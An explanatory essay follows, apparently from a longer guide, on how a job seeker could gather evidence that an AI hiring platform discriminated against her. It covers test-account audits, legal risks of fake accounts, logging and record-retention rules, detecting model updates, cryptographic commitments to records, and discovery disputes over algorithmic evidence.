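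The chat products scored 3.4 percentage points lower on average, and their results were less consistent when the researchers repeated a question. The ranking of models could also change. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking did better than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but worse in ChatGPT (90.8% to 93.9%). Adding hidden instructions that had circulated publicly did not close the gap in accuracy.

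So if Ana's expert tests only the developer's model through an API, the platform can fairly object that its product behaves differently. Test accounts avoid this problem because they use the product itself, but they give the expert less control. Wang, Baumann and colleagues could not confirm that the product and the API used exactly the same model, or rule out hidden experiments by the company, although switching accounts made no significant difference to their results.

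### Can an invented user stand in for Ana?

Matching the variety of real answers is a low standard. If a hundred real users received a hundred different lists of companies and a hundred simulated users received a hundred other lists, both sets would be equally varied, but no simulated user would have received a real person's list. Wang, Ho and Koyejo did not simulate any particular participant and check whether the simulated user got the same answers as that participant.

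Ana's expert could give a test account the conversations from Ana's export, then ask it and Ana's own account the same 20 ordinary questions about jobs. If the two accounts' answers match about as often as Ana's account gives matching answers when the questions are repeated, the test account is a reasonable substitute for hers on those questions. The result would be less convincing for employer searches, where the system may use other information about her.

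How the invented users reveal who they are also matters. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues compared answers by race and sex, using what appear to be the same 800 people. They found few significant differences after correcting for the number of comparisons. Both chatbots suggested different haircuts to men and women. Gemini also suggested different credit cards and neighbourhoods, and preliminary evidence suggested that men saw cards with slightly higher fees and areas with slightly higher incomes.

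The researchers then imitated users by adding a sentence such as "Keep in mind that I am Black" to the request. GPT-4o mini recommended the film *Black Panther* to every simulated Black user and 6% of the simulated white users. Only one of the 400 real ChatGPT users, half of whom were Black, received that recommendation. An invented bookkeeper who announces her arthritis in every message would probably exaggerate the problem in the same way, so she should mention it once, in passing, as Ana did.

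With these precautions, the audit could support the claim that the platform now recommends people with histories like Ana's less often if they have mentioned arthritis. As with any test done now, the results may not apply to the version from March.

### An average can hide the people affected

Morosini and colleagues ran their audit on X (formerly Twitter) in November 2024. They wrote 14 biographies and used GPT-4o to play each one. The model read posts and decided whether to like them, read the replies, follow the author or move on. Accounts with the same biography used the same rule for these decisions, but some had a different age, a name typical of the other sex or an internet address in a different place. The researchers then compared the amounts of political, toxic and other content in X's recommended and chronological feeds.

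Age, sex and location made little difference when averaged over all the biographies. None of the 18 average effects remained significant after correction. But when the researchers looked at each biography separately, 26 of 252 effects passed the usual 5% threshold, about twice as many as chance would produce. Joint tests indicated that the signals had some effect on every kind of content measured. A change that increased political content for one type of user could reduce it for another, and these effects cancelled out in the average.

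The researchers call these separate results exploratory because they had planned only 20 accounts for each combination. X's feed is also a different product from a hiring assistant. Still, if Ana's platform reports that arthritis makes no difference to its average user, she can cite the study and ask for the result for experienced bookkeepers in their fifties. The platform can reply that if effects vary so much, a test of one invented bookkeeper is weak evidence about anyone else.

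### If the company recognises the test

Platforms can detect invented users because their accounts may open on the same day, share an internet connection and send messages at regular intervals. Morosini and colleagues tried to avoid detection by spreading out registrations, adding pauses and routing each account through a home internet address in the right state. Even so, only 826 of their planned 1,120 accounts got through registration, and X temporarily locked some of the others.

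Failed registrations can affect the comparison. The researchers planned 280 accounts per group but ended up with 219 in the unchanged group and 191 in the group with a different location. They argue this does not bias the results, because accounts within a group were interchangeable. That is reasonable for their study, where the same rule controlled every account with the same biography. Ana's expert should still report the failures in each group, since the platform's expert will look for a pattern in them.

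A company could block a test account, which the tester would notice, or let it continue and treat it unusually well, which would be harder to notice. Uber deceived city officials in a similar way. In 2017 *The New York Times* revealed that Uber used a program called Greyball to identify people it suspected of trying to catch its drivers in cities where the service was not approved. The program showed them a false version of the app, with cars that did not exist.

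If Ana's platform put every suspected test account on the shortlist, or ranked them all too low to appear on it, the audit would find no discrimination because both versions of the bookkeeper would get the same result. Neither Morosini and colleagues nor Wang, Baumann and colleagues report special treatment of this kind, but their designs could not have ruled it out. Removing the bookkeeping qualification from a few accounts, as in a substitution test, or comparing the invented users' results with those of a few real job seekers would help to reveal it. Evidence that the platform treated test accounts differently would itself be strong evidence, because a court would want to know why it did so.

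### Is it legal to create the accounts?

Most platforms' terms of service forbid false accounts. In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues feared that breaking such terms might be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. It punishes people who access a computer "without authorization" or go beyond the access they were given.

Sandvig and other researchers sued the government in 2016 to settle the question. Two of them, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, planned to create invented job seekers and vacancies on hiring sites and compare how the sites ranked the candidates. Ana needs almost exactly the same test. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), Judge John Bates of the federal trial court in Washington held that breaking a website's terms of service does not by itself violate the Act. He then dismissed the case because the planned research was not a crime, which left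 the researchers with nothing to challenge.

The judge interpreted one criminal law. His decision did not stop a platform from closing accounts or suing for breach of contract, and other trial courts don't have to follow it. Morosini and colleagues therefore describe the decision too broadly when they say it allows researchers to violate terms of service for research.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Act for everyone in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because the Act covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who misuse information they are allowed to obtain. It left open whether a contract alone, without a technical barrier, can put part of a computer off limits. In 2022 the Justice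 Department adopted a policy that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites is not enough on its own to justify federal charges. The policy doesn't bind companies, and the department can change it.

Contract law is now the larger risk. In November 2022, a federal judge found that the data company hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly because its contractors had used fake accounts. The two companies then settled, with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. hiQ copied data on a commercial scale, and a small test would cause much less damage. The platform could still close Ana's account, so she should export her data before any test begins. The expert should not run invented users from her computer or in her name.

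Audits also raise an ethical problem. Sandvig and colleagues acknowledge that they waste the time of people who never agreed to take part. An invented vacancy might attract real applicants who need work. The expert can avoid this by searching for candidates without advertising a job.

American law gives researchers no general protection against such contract claims. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study risks such as discrimination. The Act does not give Ana a right to that data, and most job platforms are too small to be covered. The data a company supplies may also differ from what its users see, as Wang, Baumann and colleagues note. A regulator may be better able to run the test. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, lists sock-puppet audits among six methods regulators could use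 to inspect platforms.

### Will a court accept the results?

American courts have long accepted evidence from testers. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed a Black tester to sue a company that had falsely told her it had no flats available, although she never intended to rent one. In 2000 a federal appeals court in Chicago ruled that two Black women could sue under Title VII although they had applied for a job only as testers. In 2023 the Supreme Court took up a newer dispute, over hotel websites, about testers' right to sue, but dismissed it without deciding that issue.

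Ana, who wanted the work, does not need those rulings and would offer the audit as expert evidence. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, she must show that the expert more likely than not used enough data and a reliable method, and applied the method properly. Sandvig and colleagues point out that traditional audits used coin tosses and simple percentages so that lawyers and judges could follow them. Ana's expert would do well to use similarly simple methods, and to keep every conversation, failed registration and shortlist for the other side to examine.

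The platform will probably argue that an invented bookkeeper is not a real comparator, since no employer could have hired her. In an American disparate treatment case, Ana can instead present the audit as evidence of other circumstances that suggest discrimination. British and EU law allow a hypothetical comparator, so the invented bookkeeper without arthritis fits the legal test better there.

European courts have no common rule about evidence from tests. Wachter and colleagues explain that judges decide case by case what is admissible and relevant. France has gone furthest towards accepting tests. Since 2006, its criminal code has treated discrimination as an offence even if the victim applied only to prove it. But the provision refers to people who asked for a job or service, so a defendant could argue that it does not protect invented users. Ana's expert could reduce that risk by having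 a few real job seekers repeat the most important searches under their own names.

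## Can the system be examined as it was on the day?

A test run today can show how the platform treats Ana's arthritis note now, but she lost her recommendations in March. To learn what happened then, an expert would need the March system and a record of its inputs. The platform may have kept neither. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) points out that once a company updates or retires a model, the version that caused the dispute may no longer be available to examine.

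### What a replay needs

Suppose a recruiter asked for ten bookkeepers on 20 March and Ana was not among them. A log that would let an expert replay the search has eight parts:

| What the log should contain | What Ana loses without it |
|---|---|
| Input: the recruiter's exact request and its time | The expert must guess the wording, which can change who appears |
| Retrieved memory: the stored material the model received about Ana and the other candidates | Nobody can tell whether the arthritis note reached the model |
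| Hidden instructions | An instruction to favour "recent graduates" would leave no trace |
| Model version | The expert may test a model that never ranked her |
| Tool results: what maps, databases and other programs returned | If a map program wrongly put her two hours from the job, nobody would find out |
| Sampling settings: the temperature and the seed, a number that fixes the random choices | The expert cannot estimate her chances that day or repeat the draw |
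| Output: the whole ranking, with scores | Nobody knows whether she came 11th or 4,000th |
| Human step: what the recruiter saw, changed and chose | The platform can blame the recruiter, and the recruiter can blame the platform |

With the log alone, the expert can read what happened. The log might show that the model received the arthritis note, but not whether Ana would have made the list without it. To find that out, the expert also needs the saved model, so that they can run the March search with and without the note. If the platform saved the model but no log, the expert has the right system but must guess what it received.

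A written description of the system is a poor substitute for the system itself. Cen and colleagues give the example of FST, a program that analyses DNA for criminal cases. An audit of its source code found that it left out some weakly informative parts of the DNA. Neither the published method nor the documentation had mentioned this choice, which later turned out to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

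Even a complete log may not reproduce the same shortlist, because server load can change a model's arithmetic. Thinking Machines sent one request to a model 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and got 80 different answers. After its engineers rewrote the software so that load no longer affected the arithmetic, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the rewritten software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. Ana's expert could manage without exact repetition, because the test compares how often she makes the list over many runs.

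### What a test after the update can show

If the March system is gone, the expert can test only its successor. The result is indirect evidence, and its value depends on how much the two versions have in common.

Some invented figures show why. Suppose that, before any test, there is a 30% chance that the March version penalised the arthritis note. If it did, there is a 60% chance that the July version still does. If it did not, there is a 10% chance that the July version has started to. When a reliable test in July finds a penalty, the chance that there was one in March rises to

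$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.1} = 0.72$$

If the July test finds no penalty, the chance that the March version applied one falls to 16%, which is too high to rule it out. Testing the March version itself would be more informative. If that test detected 95% of real penalties and gave a false alarm 5% of the time, a positive result would raise the chance to 89% and a negative one would lower it to about 2%.

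No judge would decide the case with this formula, but both sides will argue about the 60%. The July result is strong evidence about March if the platform's records show that updates since March changed only the layout of the page. It is much weaker evidence if the platform replaced the model, because the tests of Chilean names described earlier found opposite effects in different models. A list of changes is therefore useful to Ana even if nobody kept the old model.

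The platform may also have repaired the system after she complained. In an American federal court, Rule of Evidence 407 generally prevents her from using that repair to prove that the platform was at fault. She may use it for other purposes, such as showing that a repair was possible if the platform denies this.

### How outsiders detect an unannounced change

In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of two OpenAI models in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* In the revised paper, GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%. The share of its code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

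The study showed that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but not that its abilities had declined. Many readers concluded that they had, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagreed. The first draft had tested only prime numbers, and they found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" while the June version nearly always answered "not prime", without either really checking. Much of the June code failed only because the model had put formatting marks around it.

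The researchers could test both versions because OpenAI still offered them under dated names. Ana's platform offers only the current version, so an outsider would need answers collected before the change. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two sets of answers statistically. It checked 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers distributed differently from those of the models Meta had released.

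Detecting a small change by comparing answers can take many requests. Suppose a model chooses between "include" and "skip", and an update lowers the score of "include" from 2 to 1.9 while "skip" stays at 1. At a temperature of 1, the chance of "include" falls from 73.1% to 71.1%. A tester who saw only the answers would need about 7,800 from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

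*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a method that avoids most of this work by reading the model's output probabilities, which some developers supply to programmers. It requests a single token many times, averages the probabilities to smooth out small fluctuations, and compares the average with earlier ones. The method could detect a change as small as one step of further training, and it cost about a thousandth as much as earlier methods. This makes it practical to check many models regularly.

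The method would help Ana only if her platform's developer supplied those probabilities and someone had started monitoring before March. A monitor that queries the developer's model directly would not detect changes in the platform's own instructions or memory system. To detect those, a tester would have to send the same requests through the platform every week from accounts whose memories stayed the same.

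If a monitor detected a change on 12 March and employers stopped writing to Ana on the 13th, she would have good evidence about timing, but she would still have to show how the change affected her.

### How long companies must keep records

The rules differ in what they cover as well as in how long they last:

| Rules | Who must keep records | How long | Do they cover March 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
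| Federal employment rules | Employers; employment agencies under the age law | One year | Yes |
| California employment rules | Employers and employment agencies | Four years | Yes |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers | Three years | No |
| EU AI Act | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | At least six months for logs | No |

Federal rules require employers to keep the personnel records they make, including job applications, for a year. Once someone files a discrimination charge, the employer must keep all relevant records until the case ends. Ana therefore has a reason to file early, even if her evidence is incomplete.

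The age law's rules for employment agencies fit her case better. They cover agencies' referrals of candidates and employers' "job orders", and a recruiter's request for ten bookkeepers looks much like a job order. But the rules apply only if the platform is an employment agency. They also require companies only to keep certain records they already have, not to create a log of what a model received.

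California's rules, in force since October 2025, go further by naming automated systems. Employers and other covered organisations must keep "automated-decision system data" for four years. This includes data about an applicant that went into the system, data that came out, and data used to customise the system for a particular employer. If Ana were covered, she could argue that the platform must keep both the arthritis note it fed into the search and the resulting ranking. It is less clear that the platform must keep the model, which is needed to rerun the search.

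Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to automatically record events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications. These logs are mainly meant to help companies and regulators monitor risks. The article lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. It has no such list for recruitment software, so a log could comply without containing everything needed to replay a decision.

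Article 19 requires developers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Developers must keep technical documentation, including the system's version and relevant changes to it, for ten years. A regulator could therefore learn in 2030 which version a platform used in 2028, even if the platform had deleted the record of what that version did to a particular applicant.

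These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The amending regulation postponed them, along with the other main high-risk rules, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems like the one in Ana's case. The decision about Ana was made in March 2026, so she cannot rely on the AI Act's logging rules.

### What Colorado will require from January

Colorado's new law covers versions more fully. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, according to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, so suppose that Ana lives in Denver and that the employers' silence begins in March 2027 instead.

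A Colorado law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, requires developers to keep records for at least three years after creating them. These records "include system version identifiers, changelogs" (dated lists of changes) and the notices of material updates that developers must send to deployers. An update is material if the developer knows, or should know, that it is likely to affect the system's outputs or performance in a way relevant to its intended use. A change to a default setting can be material.

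If the developer replaced the model behind Ana's assistant in March, it should have a record of the change. But a developer might send no notice if it regards a change as routine, without realizing that it lowered the ranking of people who mention an illness.

The wording is weaker for deployers. They must keep "records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" for at least three years after a decision, and these records "may include, as applicable" version identifiers and changelogs. Because of the word "may", a deployer could argue that it doesn't have to record which version ranked Ana.

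She could cite another part of the same law in reply. When a system materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the deployer must explain the system's role within 30 days and tell that person how to ask for more information, including the system's name, developer and version number, "if applicable". A deployer that never recorded which version it used can hardly give her the right number. However, the deployer only has to pass on what the developer has supplied.

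Neither list of records includes the recruiter's request, the retrieved memory, the hidden instructions or the ranking. The records are meant to show that companies followed the law, and a company can show that without being able to replay a decision. If the developer has deleted the March model, Ana can't test it, even with its version number.

### Does a recruiter's search count?

The law covers decisions about jobs, housing, education, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It excludes advertising, marketing, "differentiated product recommendations", content moderation and search. So someone who suspects a shopping assistant shows her worse offers because of her race gets no version number under this law.

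The word "search" could also cause trouble for Ana, because the platform may say that a recruiter who asks for ten bookkeepers is searching a database. She can reply that the law covers decisions about "selection for" employment and treats ranking and recommending as ways of influencing them. Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, gives her some support with an example in which an employer uses software to choose ten of 87 applicants for interview, and the other 77 must receive notices. Ana's case is different, though, because those 77 had applied for a particular job and she had not.

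The law is broad in other ways. Unlike California's privacy rules, it applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits, and to software that only guides or assists a decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

### Who enforces the Colorado duties

Ana cannot sue a company for failing to keep these records, because only the attorney general can enforce the duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. A company that knowingly or repeatedly breaks the law loses that protection. A company can start keeping logs within 60 days, but it cannot recreate the log it deleted in March. In its budget for the first year, the legislature assumes that the attorney general will need less than half of one extra full-time post.

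The records could still help Ana in a discrimination lawsuit, which the new law still allows her to bring. Colorado law requires the court in such a case to divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to their share in the violation. If employers stopped contacting Ana the day after the developer changed the model, a dated changelog would be evidence against the developer. If the model stayed the same and the platform rewrote its instructions, the changelog would be evidence against the platform.

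### Draft rules and the xAI lawsuit

Colorado's rules will determine how useful the version number is. The attorney general must adopt them before 1 January 2027 and scheduled a public hearing for 26 October, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

Under the August draft, deployers would have to supply the version number immediately through a link, or within ten business days if the person asks by email or post. They could not require proof of identity for this information. A page open to everyone might show the current version instead of the one that ranked Ana, so she should ask in writing for the version used on the date of the decision.

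The draft would also give deployers practical reasons to keep fuller logs. They would have to give Ana the personal data used in the decision, including her final rank or score and every input about her. A deployer would break the rules if it could not explain how the system had influenced the decision.

The draft is more specific about human reviews after a complaint. The deployer would have to record who the reviewer was, their training, the evidence available, the times and the written reasons. The draft has no similarly detailed list for the automated decision itself or for the recruiter's original choice.

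The department's revised draft of 6 October presumes that software influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed its output and the decision matched it. A company can rebut this with evidence from the time of the decision, for example that a recruiter independently reviewed substantial information. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission from the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that the presumption applies even to a trained reviewer who reaches the same conclusion independently. The presumption would, however, give companies a good reason to record what their recruiters did.

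Crenshaw also opposes disclosing scores, which could help people reverse-engineer a model, and asks for at least 12 months to comply. The attorney general has said only that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. EPIC, a privacy organisation, argued for stronger rules at the October hearing. Crenshaw did not expect the final version until shortly before January, so anyone relying on a detail of either draft should check it against the adopted text.

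A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI adds some uncertainty. In April 2026 xAI challenged Colorado's earlier AI law, which SB 26-189 has since replaced, and the US Justice Department joined the case. On 27 April a court paused enforcement of the earlier law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that xAI must renew its challenge within 28 days after the state issues final rules or passes a replacement law. The National Law Review instead reports that the 28 days start when the state adopts final rules for the law or its replacement, in which case a renewed challenge could come early in 2027.

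According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the new law removes many of the provisions that xAI challenged, and some or all of the claims may be moot. The lawsuit particularly targeted the old law's rules on algorithmic discrimination. The duty to keep version records is a less obvious target, but the April order did not decide whether either law is valid.

### When a company must stop deleting

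In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, even if its normal policy is to delete it. Ana can trigger this duty with a letter that says she is considering a claim. A vague request for "all data" is easy to misunderstand, so she should list the eight parts of the log, the dates, and the model and instructions used before and after the update. She should also ask the platform to suspend automatic deletion. If the platform rents its model, she should write to the developer too, although the developer may have no duty to comply if it doesn't expect to be sued.

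Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) sets the penalties for losing electronic evidence. It applies if the company should have kept the evidence, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms Ana's case, the judge can order measures to repair the harm, such as letting her present evidence about the deletion. The judge can tell jurors to presume the lost evidence was unfavourable to the company, or decide the case against the company, only if it intended to deprive her of the evidence.

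Automatic deletion does not always excuse a failure to keep evidence. During an antitrust case brought by Epic Games and others, Google let many employees' internal chats disappear after 24 hours. In 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had failed to preserve evidence and had intended to keep it from the other side. The jury was told it could infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google's case.

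If the platform deleted the March log in April and Ana first complained in May, Rule 37(e) does not help her unless the platform already expected a lawsuit when it deleted the log. Breaking a separate retention rule, such as California's, does not automatically lead to a penalty under Rule 37(e). The rule also does not help if the platform never recorded which memories it retrieved, because it concerns evidence that a company lost.

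It is also uncertain how far the duty extends to an old model. The files are electronic information like any other, but a judge must consider whether preserving them is proportionate to the case. Storing a copy is a modest request compared with keeping an old service ready to run for several years.

### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 for using its articles to train AI models. The newspaper wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence that the product reproduced its work, but OpenAI normally removed chats within 30 days after users deleted them. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete.

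The order affected most ordinary ChatGPT users, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit and may have deleted their chats because they were private. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Education customers, or businesses whose agreements with OpenAI ruled out keeping their data. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy promises to users, but Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. OpenAI's general duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep the data already saved under the order.

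Cen and colleagues cite the case as an example of disputes over whether companies must keep training data, model versions and output logs. The case shows that an American court can stop a very large service from deleting data. Ana could ask for much less, such as the logs of searches for bookkeepers near her home between February and April. A judge would find that easier to grant, and it would expose fewer strangers' conversations.

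An order like the one against OpenAI would not be enough for her, because output logs don't contain everything a model received. She would need an order that also covered the retrieved memories, the hidden instructions and the model.

### Proving that nobody changed the record

Even if the platform produces a log, Ana may suspect that someone edited it. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed a way for organisations to commit to their records and decision rules in advance without publishing them. The method, called a cryptographic commitment, works like a sealed envelope. On the day of the search, the platform calculates

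$$c = H(r \,\Vert\, m)$$

Here $m$ is the log record, $r$ is a long random number, and the bars mean that the platform joins the two. $H$ is a hash function, like the one that can reveal later changes to Ana's export. The platform publishes $c$ or sends it to a regulator, and keeps $m$ and $r$ secret. Without the random number, an outsider could guess likely records, hash each guess and look for a match with $c$.

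If a court later orders the platform to reveal $m$ and $r$, Ana's expert repeats the calculation. If the result matches the published code, nobody has changed the record since the code was published. The platform can publish one code for the whole day instead of one for every search. To do this, it hashes the codes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one code remains. With a million records, the expert needs about 20 other codes to confirm that Ana's record was among them.

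A commitment does not show that the record was true when the platform made it, or make the platform keep the record. If the platform committed to a false shortlist on 20 March, the expert would still find that the shortlist matched its code. One remedy is to give the recruiter the code with the results, so that the recruiter's own list can serve as a check. The platform can commit to its model and hidden instructions in the same way, but the expert cannot use those codes for a replay if the platform deletes the files.

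A zero-knowledge proof would guard against some false records. It would let the platform prove to Ana that the model, memory and instructions behind the published codes produce this shortlist, without showing her the model or anyone else's data.

Kroll and colleagues wanted to use such proofs to show that an organisation applied the same rule to everyone. That would expose a secret exception, but not a rule that penalises everyone with arthritis, because such a rule can be applied consistently. A more useful proof for Ana would show what the committed model returns when the note is missing and everything else, including the seed, is the same.

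These proofs require far more computing than the original answer. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one calculation by a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Faster methods have followed, but many commercial models are much larger. A platform could limit the computing by committing to every search, which requires little, and producing a proof only when someone disputes a result.

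*TOPLOC* (2025) describes a check that needs less computation than a zero-knowledge proof and can be used when an examiner is allowed to run the saved model. The system stores a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens the model generates. The examiner reruns the request and compares fingerprints, allowing for rounding differences. This would reveal whether the platform had substituted another model. The check requires more trust than a zero-knowledge proof because the examiner sees the model and the data, but it is probably more practical for a single lawsuit.

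### Privacy and cost

A full log of Ana's search would contain private information about other candidates. The candidates competed for ten places, so an exact replay needs the material the model received about all of them, which may include their illnesses and family problems. A platform that kept this material for years would become a target for hackers and be tempted to reuse the data. European data protection law also requires companies to keep personal data no longer than necessary.

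The platform could encrypt each log and have an independent organisation hold the key, so that the platform's staff could not browse the records. The organisation would destroy the key when the retention period ended. This would reduce the risk but not remove it, since a court could order the organisation to use the key or a thief could steal it. Keeping only a random sample of logs would protect more people, but the sample would probably not include Ana's search.

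A platform should keep the log at least until the deadline for a complaint has passed. If it kept the log for only the AI Act's six-month minimum, it could delete it about four months before Ana's 300-day deadline for an EEOC charge. A year would be enough if, after that, the platform still kept the records of anyone who had complained.

The cost of storage is a weaker objection. Suppose each search sends the model 400 kilobytes of text, roughly the length of a novel, and the platform handles a million searches a day. A year of logs would take about 146 terabytes. Storing them would cost about $2,900 a month at two cents per gigabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage. Security, backups and staff would cost more, but a company with a million searches a day can probably afford them.

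Old models are cheap to store as well. One with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which costs about $20 a month at the same rate. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (parameters) of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Running an old model is harder because it needs suitable hardware and software, and the developer may not want to give outsiders access. A saved model does not include the platform's hidden instructions or Ana's memories, so the platform would have to keep those itself.

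## How can a claimant get evidence that only the company holds?

The platform can refuse Ana's written request for the March log. If she sues in an American court, her lawyer can use discovery to demand documents, send written questions, question employees under oath, and subpoena the developer even if she hasn't sued it. A judge can penalise the platform if it disobeys an order to hand over the log.

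Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26, the material must be relevant to a claim or defence in the case, and the request must be proportionate. To decide whether it is proportionate, the judge weighs the burden of producing the material against its likely benefit, considering the importance of the issues, the money at stake, and each side's resources and access to the information. Ana could probably get the logs of searches for bookkeepers near her home between February and April, but probably not the logs of every search on the platform since 2020, which would cost far more to produce and add little.

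### Needing evidence to get evidence

Cen and colleagues examined 13 disputes, or groups of related disputes, over access to AI and older automated systems. They use the term "privatization of proof" for a circle in which a claimant must justify her request for access with facts that only the company has. Ana, for example, would say she needs the log to learn whether the arthritis note affected her ranking, and the platform would reply that she is guessing.

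They identify seven sources of imbalance, which in Ana's case would look like this:

| Source | What the companies have | What Ana has |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Every version they saved | The current product |
| Data | Training data and all candidates' records | Her own export |
| Documentation | Design decisions and test reports | Help pages |
| Logs | Searches, rankings and retrieved memories | Her own chats |
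| Expertise | The engineers who built the system | An expert she pays by the hour |
| Compute | Their own servers | Whatever her expert can rent |
| Infrastructure | Testing tools made for this system | General-purpose tools |

Seeing a model's code may not help much without the data it uses. Houston's school district used secret software to score teachers by their pupils' test results, and dismissed some teachers partly because of their scores. When the teachers sued, their expert saw part of the code but still could not reproduce the scores. Each score depended on the results of other teachers and pupils, so the expert needed their data too. Ana's rank similarly depends on the other bookkeepers in the search.

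Mahon Scoles (2026) argues in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* that fears about access to AI evidence are overstated, at least in housing discrimination cases, because the ordinary discovery rules have worked well. On this view, the harder task comes before suing, when the claimant must find enough facts to write a complaint that survives dismissal.

The two accounts are partly compatible, since a claimant who can't write a plausible complaint never reaches discovery. Cen and colleagues chose cases they already knew or found through a casebook, news reports and citations, so their study is good evidence of how companies resist disclosure, but not of how often they succeed.

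### When a company says a description is enough

Ana's platform could offer a list of its ranking factors and argue she needs nothing more. The makers of TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect, have often won with a similar argument. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court overturned an order to give a defendant the program's source code. The court reasoned that published articles and patents already explained the method and studies had tested the program's reliability.

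A New Jersey appeals court disagreed in *State v. Pickett* (2021). The program's developer or law enforcement had carried out 35 of the 36 validation studies. All the studies the prosecution cited also predated the version used in the case. The court ordered disclosure so that the defence could check whether the code did what the articles described.

Cen and colleagues found 24 cases in which defendants and prosecutors disputed the disclosure of TrueAllele's code, and courts refused to order it in 21. In each of the three successful cases, the defence could point to errors that independent reviewers had found in comparable software. These were all criminal cases about one product, so they do not predict Ana's chances in a civil lawsuit. But she would have a better chance with a specific reason to doubt the system, such as a test in which the arthritis note lowered a candidate's ranking.

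Relying on descriptions and studies can be reasonable, because testing a program on known samples may reveal more about its accuracy than reading thousands of lines of code. However, a study of average accuracy can miss a fault that affects few people, and a study of an earlier version can miss a fault introduced by an update. Ana could cite the *Pickett* court's point about versions if her platform relied on a bias test from before March.

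Courts have also treated access to a person's own inputs and outputs as enough to challenge a score. Eric Loomis received a six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin after a program called COMPAS rated him likely to reoffend. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court held that he had no right to see how the program weighted his answers. The court reasoned that he could check the answers and challenge the score, and that studies elsewhere had found the program reasonably accurate. But it required future reports to warn judges that the method was secret and that nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population.

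Such a warning would not tell Ana whether the note had lowered her rank.

Some claimants have obtained much more. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, disabled people in Idaho challenged a formula that had cut their care budgets. The state had to produce the data behind the formula, the weight of each variable, and every participant's inputs and results. The claimants also asked for tests of accuracy and bias, but the state had never run any. But the formula was much simpler than a language model, and the claimants had constitutional rights against the government. Ana does not have those rights against a private platform.

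### When a company says a human decided

If software only displays information and a person makes the decision, how the software works may be irrelevant. The Canadian government argued this in *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), after an immigration officer refused a study permit. The officer had used Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that condenses applicants' files and offers ready-made reasons for refusal. The applicants argued that this layout had constrained the officer's judgement.

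The Federal Court accepted that Chinook merely organised information, so it did not order the government to produce the officer's working notes or the spreadsheets, which immigration staff deleted every day. The judge remarked that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice" but did not order a change. Cen and colleagues point out that the applicants could not investigate whether Chinook had influenced the officer, because the court had already accepted that it only organised information.

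The same argument has slowed *Huskey v. State Farm*. Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner, sued the insurer in December 2022, and a second Black homeowner, Riian Wynn, joined the case in March 2023. They said that State Farm's software for spotting fraudulent or complicated claims put Black customers through more checks and delays. In their survey of about 800 State Farm customers, Black customers were 39% more likely to have had to send extra paperwork. In September 2023 the judge found that they "plausibly allege a connection" between State Farm's policy and the disparities, according to Bloomberg's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023). The survey got them this far because they could conduct it without State Farm's help.

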